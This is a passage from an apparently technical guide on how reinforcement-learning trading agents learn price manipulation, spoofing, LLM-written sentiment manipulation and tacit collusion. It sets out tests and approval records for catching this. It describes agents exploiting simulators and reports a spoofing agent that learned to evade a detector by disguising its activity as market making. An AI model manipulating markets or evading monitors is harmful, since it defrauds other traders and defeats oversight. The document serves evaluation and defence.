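The agent's net gain is highest when a is about 0.07. It then gains about 0.0011 from moving the price and pays about 0.0006 in temporary impact, which leaves about 0.0005. If δ is 1 and the other settings stay the same, the formula becomes 0.021a² − 0.126a², or −0.105a², so the agent loses money at any trade size. The reward function is the same in both markets, but this manipulation is profitable only in the first.

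Linear impact alone doesn't make a simulator safe. With δ = 1, the expected profit of any round trip in this model is (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared trades. This is negative with these settings, but if κ were below θ/2, every round trip would be profitable on average, and larger ones would earn more, because each trade fills before its own permanent impact reaches the price. The Almgren–Chriss environment used for the NASDAQ 100 tests avoids this by charging each trade half of the permanent shift it causes.

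### Learning from 500 episodes

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent with DDPG for 500 episodes. The agent observed only its inventory, the time and the market price, and had no formula for impact. They compared it with a method that was given the correct equations but not the values of θ, κ and δ. This method estimated those values from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each executed at a constant speed, and then used the estimates to calculate the best round trip.

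The table shows average final cash over 1,000 test simulations, in units of 0.0001. The first two methods use the true parameters. One buys at a constant speed and then sells at a different constant speed, while the other can vary every trade.

| Method | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters, two speeds | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| True parameters, any speeds | 23 | 25 | 48 |
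| Parameters estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| DDPG, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The DDPG agent made a statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility, but no method did at the highest. The apparent rise in profit with volatility in the first two rows is due to chance, since noise does not change the expected profit of a fixed series of trades.

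The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the last one. Its average profit of 0.0005 is about the most this pattern can earn, although other patterns earn more.

The comparison with the estimation method is less convincing. At the middle volatility, the method used 500 orders to estimate δ as 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1. It then traded as if its estimates were exact. A version that traded less when its estimates were uncertain would probably lose much less. The method's results are also averages over 100 repetitions, while the DDPG results appear to come from a single trained agent. With 5,000 orders at the middle volatility, the method's average cash differed significantly from zero in 5% of repetitions, which is about what chance alone would produce.

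There is also a problem with the reward. The paper gives the reward at each step as

r = Sv − κv²,

but the cash from each trade is −Sv − κv², because a buyer pays the price. The printed reward therefore counts the cost of a purchase as income. Taken one step at a time, it is highest at v = S/(2κ), which is always a purchase. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, which makes the reward nearly equal to the cash flow, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Both directions are equally profitable in this model, so the agent's choice to buy first came from the sign in the reward and not from any advantage of buying first.

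The reward as printed does not explain the size of the trades either. At any price above about 0.01, it favours buying the maximum of 15 units at each step, and a round trip with purchases that large would lose about 28. The spread of the test results implies purchases of only about 0.05 units. Either something else in the training kept the trades small or the code used a different reward. The trained agent manipulated the price profitably, but it is unclear whether it learned to do so by being rewarded for profit.

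### Two earlier studies

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave a simulated trader a choice between honest and manipulative actions and calculated the best policy. When both kinds of action cost 1, spoofing was among the best actions in most states. When manipulative actions cost 4.53, to represent fines, spoofing was never the best choice. Making spoofing less reliable deterred it less than the higher cost did, and it remained optimal in some states even when it worked only 10% of the time.

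In the model, the spoofer pays the fine every time. If regulators caught one spoofer in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect on a trader who cares only about average profit. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) also models spoofing as a choice with an expected fine, and finds that the investor relies on it less as the fine rises. These studies show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether an agent would discover it, because the researchers supplied it as an action.

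*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm to evolve trading strategies in a market with 900 programmed traders. Each of the 10,000 candidate strategies was a list of 800 actions, which could be to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta included no action designed to manipulate prices. Over 1,500 generations, the algorithm repeatedly kept the most profitable candidates and recombined them with random changes.

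The winning list began with heavy buying. The price kept rising after the buying slowed because the other traders followed the trend, and the program then sold to them at the higher price. When Mizuta switched off the program's impact on prices, this pattern disappeared. The program instead bought shares because they were priced below the fixed value he assigned to any left at the end.

This is clear evidence that selection for profit alone can produce manipulation, but manipulation was easy in this market. The programmed traders could give the price trend a weight of up to 100, and the share's fundamental value a weight of at most 1. They also made the same random choices in every simulation, so the algorithm could fit its list to one sequence of events. Mizuta also ran the experiment only once.

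### Spoofing from ordinary orders

An agent can spoof using only ordinary orders. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, model a market maker that can place small or large limit orders, use market orders or do nothing. It observes its inventory and whether the order book has more buy or sell orders. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus the usual penalty on squared inventory. None of these actions is manipulative on its own, but placing a large order on one side and then a small order on the other can be.

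This can be profitable because other traders react to the balance of the book. García Arenas (2025) measured this reaction on Nasdaq in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a later version of the work. A limit order to sell Apple shares at the best ask had a 19% chance of being filled within a second when buy orders dominated the book, 13% when the book was balanced and 10% when sell orders dominated.

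For all six shares in the study, the best policy included manipulation over a range of inventory penalties. A smaller penalty made manipulation more common because the market maker was penalised less if its large order filled. Manipulation became less common as the spread narrowed and disappeared when there was no spread. Sometimes the market maker was better off if its large order filled, because it could then close the position quickly at a profit. García Arenas counts manipulation as spoofing only when the market maker is better off if the order does not fill.

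The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best policy, but PPO failed to find one even in the much-studied broker game. The result also assumes that a large order from the market maker usually shifts the balance of the book, and that other traders then respond as they do to a real imbalance. The Nasdaq data show how traders respond when buy orders really outnumber sell orders, but not whether they would respond the same way to a false order.

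### An agent that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained agents in the ABIDES simulator alongside 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. The agents used Q-learning, a simple value-based algorithm. Their reward was realised profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. They trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more.

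To measure spoofing, Byrd wrote a program that spoofed deliberately, then trained a neural network to recognise its behaviour. The network scores a trader's last 20 actions between 0 and 1, using only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. In a test on about 520,000 sequences, the chosen network wrongly flagged 36 and missed one.

Byrd then used the recogniser in two ways. In the first, he multiplied the reward for closing a profitable position by (1 − Θ), where Θ is the recogniser's score. In the second, he left the reward unchanged but multiplied the estimated value of each possible action by (1 − Θ) before the agent chose one.

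| Agent | Recogniser's score | Average daily profit | Result for traders who use the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hand-written policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learned, unable to place waiting orders or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learned, unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learned, with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learned, with adjusted action values | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

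The unrestricted agent learned to spoof, although its reward included only profit and costs. Both ways of using the recogniser cut the agent's spoofing score by at least 90%, and profit fell by about two-thirds.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents remained profitable without learning to spoof. A reason to doubt this is that traders who used the order book still lost about 50 times as much as they did with the honest policy (last column). The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that uses waiting orders, which the restricted agent could not place. Or they may have kept influencing the order book in ways the recogniser did not detect. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

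### What a recogniser leaves uncovered

A proportional penalty may be too weak when manipulation is very profitable. The unrestricted agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. If those were the only two strategies available, a spoofing agent with a score of 0.9 would still receive a reward of about $6,200 a day, compared with $405 for honest trading. Honest trading would earn the higher reward only if the spoofing agent's score exceeded 0.993.

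Adjusting action values can also make a suspicious action look better than an innocent one when their values are negative. If two actions both have an estimated value of −2 and the recogniser gives the suspicious one a score of 0.9, its value rises to −0.2. Subtracting a penalty from the value would avoid this problem.

A recogniser also detects only behaviour similar to its training examples. Byrd's recogniser was trained on one hand-written spoofer and is given 20 actions at a time, so it could miss a slower pattern. Its input leaves out prices and quantities, which were not needed to identify that spoofer but might matter for another. Once the recogniser's score affects the agent's reward, training rewards profitable behaviour that the recogniser misses. Byrd cites an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by disguising its activity as market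 making.

Banning cancellations is more reliable against spoofing, but market makers need to cancel orders when prices change. A ban also does not prevent manipulation through completed trades, and the agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained never cancelled an order.

### An agent that can post messages

A trading agent may also influence prices with words. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a TD3 agent choose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative its next social-media post should be. A small Llama model wrote the posts. A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. Both traded in a replay of real Nasdaq orders, and all the posts stayed inside the simulation.

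The agent's reward was the percentage change in its account value, and it had no instruction to mislead anyone. Its average daily profit across eight shares and one fund rose about 50%, from $533 without posts to $803 with them. Profit rose for seven of the nine assets. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the second trader through its posts.

The evidence for this is weak. With posts, the second trader lost about $2.50 a day more, far less than the agent's extra $270. The rest could have come from the replayed orders or from chance. Daily profits varied so much that the $270 difference has a standard error of about $200 if the runs were independent. Comparing the same days with and without posts might reduce that error. Byrd reports these results only for the periods on which the agent trained. The second trader also could not learn to ignore misleading posts.

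A useful control would keep the trained agent but replace its posts with neutral ones. If its profit fell, the content of the posts had been helping it. The developer could then check whether the agent tends to post positive messages just before it sells.

### How to test for manipulation

The most direct test is to run the same agent with and without its own price impact, using the same random events. Impact normally reduces profit, so removing it should increase the agent's profit unless the agent makes money by manipulating prices, in which case its profit should fall. In the 21-step example, switching off permanent impact turns an expected profit of 0.0005 into a loss of 0.0006.

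The simulator must close the agent's position at the end, because an agent that buys heavily and values its shares at the new price will seem to profit from its impact. To test for spoofing, the developer also has to hide the agent's waiting orders from the other traders, since a spoofer moves prices without trading. A drop in profit in this test is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a market maker may earn less for a legitimate reason, such as sellers no longer seeing its attractive bid.

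Testing the original agent with price impact switched off shows how much of its current profit depends on moving the price. Retraining the agent without impact, as in Mizuta's second experiment, instead shows what it would learn if manipulation were impossible.

The second test is to inspect cancelled orders. It is suspicious if the agent places large orders on one side while trying to trade on the other, and cancels them as soon as the smaller order fills. A high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence, because honest market makers also cancel often. The developer can then rerun the simulation with the large orders blocked. If profit falls even though those orders almost never filled, they were probably making money by influencing other traders. If the agent has a critic, the developer can also check whether it assigns a higher value to the large order filling or not filling. García Arenas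 uses this comparison to separate spoofing from other manipulation, but critics can be unreliable, so simulating both outcomes is safer.

The third test varies the impact function. The table compares four versions of permanent impact on the same trades (20 purchases of 0.07 units and one sale), with temporary impact unchanged.

| Permanent impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Exponent 0.1 | 0.0005 |
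| Exponent 0.5 | −0.0002 |
| Exponent 1 | −0.0005 |
| None | −0.0006 |

A strategy whose profit depends this strongly on one uncertain setting is probably exploiting the simulator. The developer should also retrain the agent under each version, because it may adapt. With an exponent of 0.5, smaller trades make the same pattern profitable again, although the best expected profit is only about 0.00001.

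The choice of other traders in the test also matters. Gu (2024) describes a simulated market in which some traders ignore the order book and others use it to predict prices. Only those who use it can be spoofed. If a test market has no such traders, the agent has no one to spoof, so looking honest there doesn't show how it would behave on an exchange.

### Would it work on a real exchange?

These agents may have learned to exploit simulators and could fail in real markets, where a trade's effect on the price partly fades, other traders can learn from their losses, and noise can make a small advantage hard to detect. At the highest volatility that Tsaknaki and colleagues tested, an agent with an expected profit of 0.0005 per round trip would need about 30,000 round trips before its average profit was twice the standard error.

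However, that volatility may be too high. The researchers calculated it by scaling Microsoft's daily volatility to the length of a typical large order, but applied it to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the whole order, it would be about 0.0037 per step, close to the middle level, where the agent made a significant profit. This correction makes the noise more realistic, but the impact formula is still a simplification.

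There is better evidence that spoofing works outside simulators, because people have done it. García Arenas cites a study of Korea Exchange data in which spoofers made substantial extra profits. According to Byrd, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. These cases show that opportunities to profit from spoofing exist, but not that a learned agent would find the same strategy.

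A manipulative strategy can also do harm when it makes no money. If an agent learned in a simulator to place and cancel large orders, it may keep doing so on an exchange where the orders fool nobody, and other traders and regulators will still see them. Training on replayed prices avoids this problem, but only until the developer retrains the agent on its live results, which include the effect of its orders on prices.

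## Testing how several learning agents behave together

An agent that passes every test for manipulation may still take part in a pattern that needs more than one trader. Most traders in those tests followed fixed rules, but on an exchange, some of the agent's rivals may also be learning. Learning agents adjust to one another's trades, so each agent's environment changes as the others train. For this reason, Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough.

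### Why rivals can gain by holding back

Suppose two agents both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price. Each unit either agent buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Agent 1 buys | Agent 2 buys | Price rise | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

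The first row is the competitive benchmark, a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can earn more by changing only its own order. The second row is the cartel benchmark, the most the two can earn if they share the profit equally. The third row shows the incentive to deviate, since an agent whose rival buys 3 units earns most by buying 4.5.

A threat of punishment can remove this temptation. Deviating once earns an extra $2.25. If both agents then buy 4 units for the next two periods, the deviator loses $2 in each, which comes to $3.71 with a discount factor of 0.95. One period of punishment would cost the deviator only $1.90, which is less than the gain from deviating.

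The threat of punishment works only if the agents can detect a deviation, and they see the price rather than each other's orders. If they punish whenever the price rises by more than $6.75, their ability to detect a deviation depends on how much random orders move the price. When those movements have a standard deviation of $0.50, deviating raises the chance of punishment from 7% to 93%, for an expected loss of about $3.20. When the standard deviation is $10, the chance rises only from 47% to 53%, and the expected loss is about $0.20, so deviating is profitable.

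### A market of learning speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a richer market with the same incentives. In each period, traders exchange a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value v varies around an average v̄. Two or more speculators know v before they trade. Noise traders place random orders with standard deviation σ. A third group ignores news about v and trades −ξ(p − v̄), buying when the price p is below v̄ and selling when it is above, and it trades more when ξ is larger.

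A market maker sees only y, the combined order of the speculators and noise traders. It wants to avoid both inventory and pricing errors, and sets

p = [ξy + ξ²v̄ + θE(v|y)] / (ξ² + θ),

where E(v|y) is its best estimate of the value given the orders, and θ is the weight on pricing errors. When ξ is large, the price mostly balances buying and selling. As ξ approaches zero, the price approaches the market maker's best estimate, which makes it efficient.

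Each speculator is a separate Q-learning agent whose reward is only its own profit, (v − p)x, on an order of x units. It observes the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, its Q-table has 46,500 entries. The agents cannot communicate.

Dou and colleagues measure the result with

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the agents' average profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the cartel profit. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. In the $12 example, agents that buy 3.5 units each earn $17.50, so Δ is 0.75 although they have moved only halfway from the competitive order to the cartel order.

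With two speculators, ξ at 500 and σ at 0.1, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 training sessions. Despite this high Δ, the agents' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 12.5% above that level.

### Profit sustained by threats

When noise was low and ξ was high, the agents learned something close to the threat in the example. Dou and colleagues explain the process in four steps:

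1. Early in training, the agents trade mostly at random. Aggressive trading, meaning large orders in response to news, does well against random rivals, so its estimated value is high.
2. As exploration declines, all the agents trade aggressively. Their profits fall, and so does the estimated value of aggressive trading.
3. In states where the last price moved only moderately with the asset's value, cautious trading eventually has the higher estimate. When all the agents trade cautiously, the price again moves moderately, so the same state returns and profits stay high.
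4. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimate. The agents therefore trade aggressively, which acts as a punishment.

None of this requires an agent to work out what its rivals did.

The researchers tested the trained agents by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order produced no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% were each followed by a similar burst of aggressive trading lasting about two periods. Forcing one speculator to trade more had the same effect. When the researchers retrained the agents without the last price among their inputs, Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the extra profit depended on reacting to past prices.

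The evidence for a deliberate-looking punishment scheme is weaker. The shocks all moved the price in the same direction as extra aggression would have, so they don't show whether the agents would react the same way to a smaller price move than usual. The researchers found that small deviations were not profitable, but the agents' behaviour did not meet the strictest standard, which requires every threat to be worth carrying out.

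### Profit sustained by shared mistakes

Supra-competitive profits also appeared when noise was high, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent correctly values aggressive trading at 10 and cautious trading at 9, and each new result moves the relevant estimate 10% of the way towards that result. A loss of 30 from aggressive trading cuts its estimate to 6. The agent switches to cautious trading and seldom tries aggressive trading again, so the estimate stays too low. A gain of 50 would instead raise the estimate to 14, but the agent would then keep trading aggressively, and ordinary results would bring the estimate back towards 10.

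Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. The effect is strongest for large orders, because random price moves cost them more. Each agent ends up trading more cautiously than is best for it, but because they all do, they all earn more than they would in competition. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, because the agents discard aggressive trades too early. When the researchers forced one agent in this market to trade more, it earned more at its rival's expense, and the rival did not react.

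| | Threats | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low | High, or any level tested when ξ is low |
| ξ, the response of investors who ignore news | High | High or low |
| Reaction to a deviation | Aggressive trading | None |
| Effect of more noise on Δ | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of a higher discount factor | Higher | Little change |
| Effect of many more speculators | Lower | Lower |

Threats dominated only when noise was very low. A rough calculation puts a typical competitive order at about 156 units when ξ is 500. If the paper's logarithms are natural, threats dominated when σ was below about 3 units, or 2% of such an order, and over-pruning dominated when σ was above about 20 units, or 13%. Goldstein says in a later summary that collusion did not appear at middling noise levels, but the 2025 paper reports supra-competitive profits across the whole range, with a dip in the middle.

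Theory supports the condition on efficiency more firmly than the experiments do. Dou and colleagues proved that threats cannot work when ξ is small enough relative to θ. In an efficient market, informed traders keep their orders small enough to hide among the noise, so prices reveal little about what any of them did. Their experiment with a low ξ used ξ = 5 and θ = 0.1, and the pricing formula then gives the efficient estimate a weight of only 0.1/25.1, or 0.4%. Cutting ξ from 500 to 5 mainly made the speculators' orders about 100 times smaller while the noise stayed the same. The noise effect alone may therefore explain why threats disappeared in that experiment.

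### Who pays

When speculators hold back, prices become less accurate because less of their information reaches the market. In the $12 example, the price rises by $8 under competition, leaving an error of $4, and by $6 under a cartel, leaving an error of $6. Dou and colleagues found that higher Δ was associated with larger pricing errors, less informative prices and lower liquidity under both mechanisms. They measure liquidity by how little the market maker's inventory changes when noise traders place an order.

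With ξ at 500 and low noise, the two speculators earned about 54 each, almost all of it from the investors who ignored news. Those investors lost about 108 in total and would have lost about 98 to competing speculators, so coordination accounts for roughly 10 of their loss. With σ at 100, the speculators again earned 54 each. Of that combined 108, 88 came from these investors and 20 from noise traders.

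Limiting the agents' memory might seem an obvious remedy, since threats depend on it. Dou and colleagues warn that this could make over-pruning worse.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in the 2025 paper only update their estimates after each result. Later work by the same researchers adds a planning module that lets an agent anticipate how its trades will change future conditions. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where some investors buy because prices have risen and the traders who would normally correct prices have limited funds.

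Several planning agents can profit from the trend-followers by buying together when good news arrives, pushing the price above the asset's value, and then selling gradually. This strategy is harder to sustain than trading less, because each agent gains by selling before the others once the price is far too high. If no bubble forms, the others also have few ways to punish an agent that deviated. In the simulations, agents still learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating when trend-following was strong. According to Goldstein, the simpler Q-learning agents did not learn to do this.

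Unlike a single agent's pump-and-dump, this pattern depends for its profit on several agents buying and selling at compatible times. It makes prices overshoot, so it does more damage than trading too cautiously. The result depends heavily on the trend-followers, as it did in Mizuta's experiment with a single program.

### Two agents selling at once

Execution agents can also gain by holding back. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of PPO agents that each had to sell 100 units in ten steps, starting at a price of 10. Each unit sold lowers the execution price for both agents by 0.002 in that step and the market price by 0.001 for all later steps. With these settings, two simple schedules produce the following costs, measured as the shortfall from selling everything at the starting price:

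| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units for ten steps | 10 units for ten steps | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| 12.5 units for eight steps | 10 units for ten steps | 12.38 | 14.00 |
| 12.5 units for eight steps | 12.5 units for eight steps | 13.75 | 13.75 |

Whichever schedule the other agent follows, the faster one is cheaper. But both agents pay more when both sell quickly.

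All ten pairs that Koulouris and Campajola trained had lower costs than the competitive benchmark, but higher costs than if both agents had sold evenly. Memory appears to matter here. In an earlier study they summarise, agents that could see past prices and their own past trades within an episode held back more often and more persistently. Making agents focus more on the current price alone did not have this effect.

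Too little exploration can also produce unusually low costs, because the agents may never discover that selling faster pays. The researchers therefore checked that both agents had tried trades larger and smaller than the competitive amount at every step where they had a choice. Costs during training also repeatedly approached the competitive level, so the agents had experienced competition.

To find a profitable deviation, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule. They then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of that deviation and let it follow its own policy afterwards. The other agent sold more in steps 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. In every pair, the deviator lost more from this response than it would have gained without one. The response cost the other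 agent almost nothing on average, although nearby schedules would have been better for it and less harmful to the deviator.

This is more direct evidence of punishment than low costs alone, but it covers a narrow case. The changes in the other agent's trades were at most about 0.1 units per step, compared with an average sale of 10. Random price movements were practically zero, which is when threats should work best. The loss exceeded the gain in all 10,000 test cases. However, with so little noise, the 500 episodes for each pair were nearly identical, so the evidence effectively comes from ten training runs. A larger or longer deviation might still have been profitable.

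### A response that looks like punishment

The dispute over such responses began with product pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning agents selling competing products learned to charge high prices. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. They concluded that this punishment kept prices high.

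Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same setting and reproduced the pattern. Prices averaged 0.67 on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze the agents' policies and ran several tests of the explanation.

The first test forced an agent to raise its price, which should help its rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway. A rule that punishes any departure from the usual price could produce this response, so the result does not settle whether the cut was punishment. It does show that rivals cut their prices in response to more than undercutting.

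The return to high prices was also less informative than it seemed. Each agent chose from 15 prices and saw only the last price each agent had set, so a pair could be in 225 states. Once the policies were frozen, each state led to exactly one next state. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so high prices would return after any disturbance. Pairs with random policies returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time and trained pairs did so 99% of the time, so training strengthened the tendency but did not create all of it.

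The most important test computed the best possible response to each partner's frozen policy. On average, this response earned 17.5% more than the agent's learned policy. The partner's reaction therefore deterred a single price cut followed by a return to normal, but not a better-planned deviation. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable under the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable.

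The high prices depended on the two agents having trained together. In the final test, which paired agents from separate training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had run the same test with learning switched on, and the agents' profits fell sharply before partly recovering over tens of thousands of periods.

### Different algorithms and agents without memory

Mixing kinds of agent can disrupt coordination too. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their trained agents with nine hand-written strategies, the price index averaged 0.155 and never exceeded about 0.22 for any strategy. One strategy would charge the high price until the trained agent undercut it, then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained agents undercut it. The trained agents were no longer learning during the test, so it does not show what different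 algorithms would learn if they trained together.

An agent cannot use threats if it ignores everything that its rival's past trades can affect. The rival's trade today then changes only today's profit, so the rival should maximise its profit in each period separately. If both agents are like this and both choose correctly, they reach the competitive benchmark, provided there is only one such benchmark.

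The condition that agents "choose correctly" matters because agents without memory can still earn supra-competitive profits by mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite Hansen, Misra and Pai, who found high prices among simple algorithms that could not punish. They also cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose short-sighted agents moved to competitive prices once they updated the estimated value of every price after each period, not just the one they had charged. Better learning can therefore remove one source of supra-competitive profit, but in agents with memory it may also make threats easier to learn.

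### What counts as collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say that their agents have no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead use an economic definition, under which agents collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short term by deviating in a way that would harm the others. This definition includes over-pruning.

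The definition of collusion used in much of the pricing literature also requires a system of rewards and punishments. Under that definition, over-pruning is not collusion, but the execution agents' behaviour might be. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso further require that the punishment make even the best deviation unprofitable. Their own agents fail this test, and Koulouris and Campajola have not applied it to theirs.

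Other traders get the same prices under either definition, so the harm to them is the same, but the definition affects the remedy. Removing past prices from the agents' inputs should stop behaviour that depends on a threat, but not behaviour that comes from a shared mistake. Separating two agents that trained together should stop a habit that only they share. Explicit coordination through messages, as between the language-model sellers in the double auctions, is closer to what the law already covers.

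### From product prices to trading

The high prices in Calvano's setting and the failures in the 2026 audit were both observed in product pricing, where agents see each other's exact prices and demand is not random. Trading agents usually see a market price that also reflects orders from outside traders, so threats should be harder to sustain. The argument about 225 states does not apply directly to a noisy market or to a neural network that observes continuous prices. The tests can still be used, because they need only frozen agents and a simulator.

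Re-matching matters particularly for trading. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per minute of a US trading day, even 20 million periods would take about 200 years. Firms would therefore train mostly in simulators, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge, and competing firms' agents would first trade against each other on the exchange. If trading resembles product pricing, much of the coordination learned in training would then disappear. Some might return if the agents kept learning, since tens of thousands of one-minute periods take only a few months.

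Over-pruning may be more durable, because an agent that has learned to trade too cautiously does not rely on a familiar partner and should behave the same way with a new one. If so, the same mistake could appear across firms that use similar algorithms, even if their agents never trained together. Nobody appears to have tested this by pairing Dou and colleagues' agents with new partners, though the test would take little effort.

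Goldstein argues that findings from simulations carry over well to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know whether they are in an experiment. But an agent can still behave differently on a real exchange, because prices and rivals respond differently there. Goldstein also notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so it is hard to check the simulations against real trading.

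### How to run the tests

A developer can test for coordination in this order:

1. Calculate the competitive and cartel profits in the same simulator, with the same noise and trading costs. In a complex market with no known solution, train agents to respond to each other until neither can improve, and train one controller for all the accounts to estimate the cartel profit.
2. Train at least ten groups of agents with separate seeds, then freeze them and switch off exploration. Report Δ for every group, along with the profit in money, because a high Δ can correspond to a small gain.
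3. Force one agent to trade more for one period, then less, and compare each result with an undisturbed run that uses the same random events. Repeat this with an order from a noise trader. A reaction only to larger orders is better evidence of punishment than a reaction to everything.
4. Train a new agent against the frozen policies, letting them respond to its trades. If it earns more than the agent it replaced, the original behaviour was not fully deterring deviations. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, because training may have failed.
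5. Re-match agents across training runs. Ten pairs give ten original matches and 90 new ones between a first agent and a second agent from different runs. Test them first with learning off, and then with learning on to see whether coordination returns and how quickly.
6. Replace some agents with ones trained by another algorithm, and with competitive hand-written traders. Then train a mixed group from the start, since frozen agents may do badly with any unfamiliar partner.
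7. Retrain without past prices, and separately with more noise. Threats should weaken in both cases, while over-pruning should become stronger with more noise.

Together, the results narrow down the explanation. If Δ falls sharply after re-matching and a new agent can exploit the old ones, the profit probably came from a habit specific to the original group. If Δ stays high after re-matching and no agent reacts to a forced deviation, over-pruning is more likely. If profits are at the competitive level, neither is a serious concern in that market, even if the agents' trades are closely correlated.

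### Herding is a different problem

In Dou and colleagues' model, speculators coordinate by trading less than they would if they were competing. Correlated trades are not evidence of collusion, because the speculators all know the same value and so buy and sell together even when they compete.

Herding means that many traders take the same side of the market, either because they copy each other or because similar models draw the same conclusion from the same data. The agents may have no effect on each other's decisions and may all lose money. Suppose 100 agents place orders with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares each. If the orders are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two agents, it rises to

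1,000 × √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.3) ≈ 55,400 shares.

By the square-root law, an order 5.5 times as large moves the price about 2.4 times as much. Each agent could still look safe when tested alone, because its own order is only about 1,000 shares.

Such correlations are plausible when agents share a model, as all 3,505 user-funded cryptocurrency agents did. Prompts can strengthen them, as explicit guidance did in Hansen and Lee's experiments.

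To separate the causes, a developer can run many copies of an agent on the same news while hiding all recent prices and trades. If the copies' behaviour is still correlated, the correlation comes from the shared model and data, since the copies can no longer react to each other. If the correlation disappears, the agents were copying or responding to one another, and the profit benchmarks and forced deviations can help show which. Mixing algorithms may reduce coordination without reducing herding if all the agents still use the same news and forecasting model, so the developer should vary the inputs as well as the learning algorithm.

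## Approving, monitoring and re-testing the agent

The reward, the market, the training run and the selection test all shape an agent's behaviour, so an approval can cover only one trained policy, from one recorded training setup, in stated market conditions. Rerunning the same code with another seed produces a new policy that nobody has tested. Moret and Lillo's market maker did well in its balanced training market but lost money when trading became one-sided for long periods. Its approval should therefore state which markets it covers, for example those where buy orders make up 45% to 55% of the total, and what staff should do when the share leaves that range.

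### What the record should hold

The record needs at least these items:

- **Policy:** the saved network, with a checksum that reveals any later change to the file. For a language-model trader, this means the exact model version, prompt and tools.
- **Data:** the assets, dates and supplier, and the period reserved for the final test.
- **Simulator version:** the cost model, the order of events and the rules for filling orders.
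- **Reward code:** the code itself as well as the formula, because the two can differ, as they may have in Tsaknaki and colleagues' study.
- **Settings:** the algorithm, discount factor, exploration and length of training.
- **Seeds:** every seed the developer ran, with its result.
- **Number of trials:** all of them, including abandoned ones, because nobody can calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio without this number.
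- **Selection rule:** the metric, the test dates and the way the developer chose the checkpoint.
- **Limits:** the largest position, order and daily loss, and the market conditions that the approval covers.

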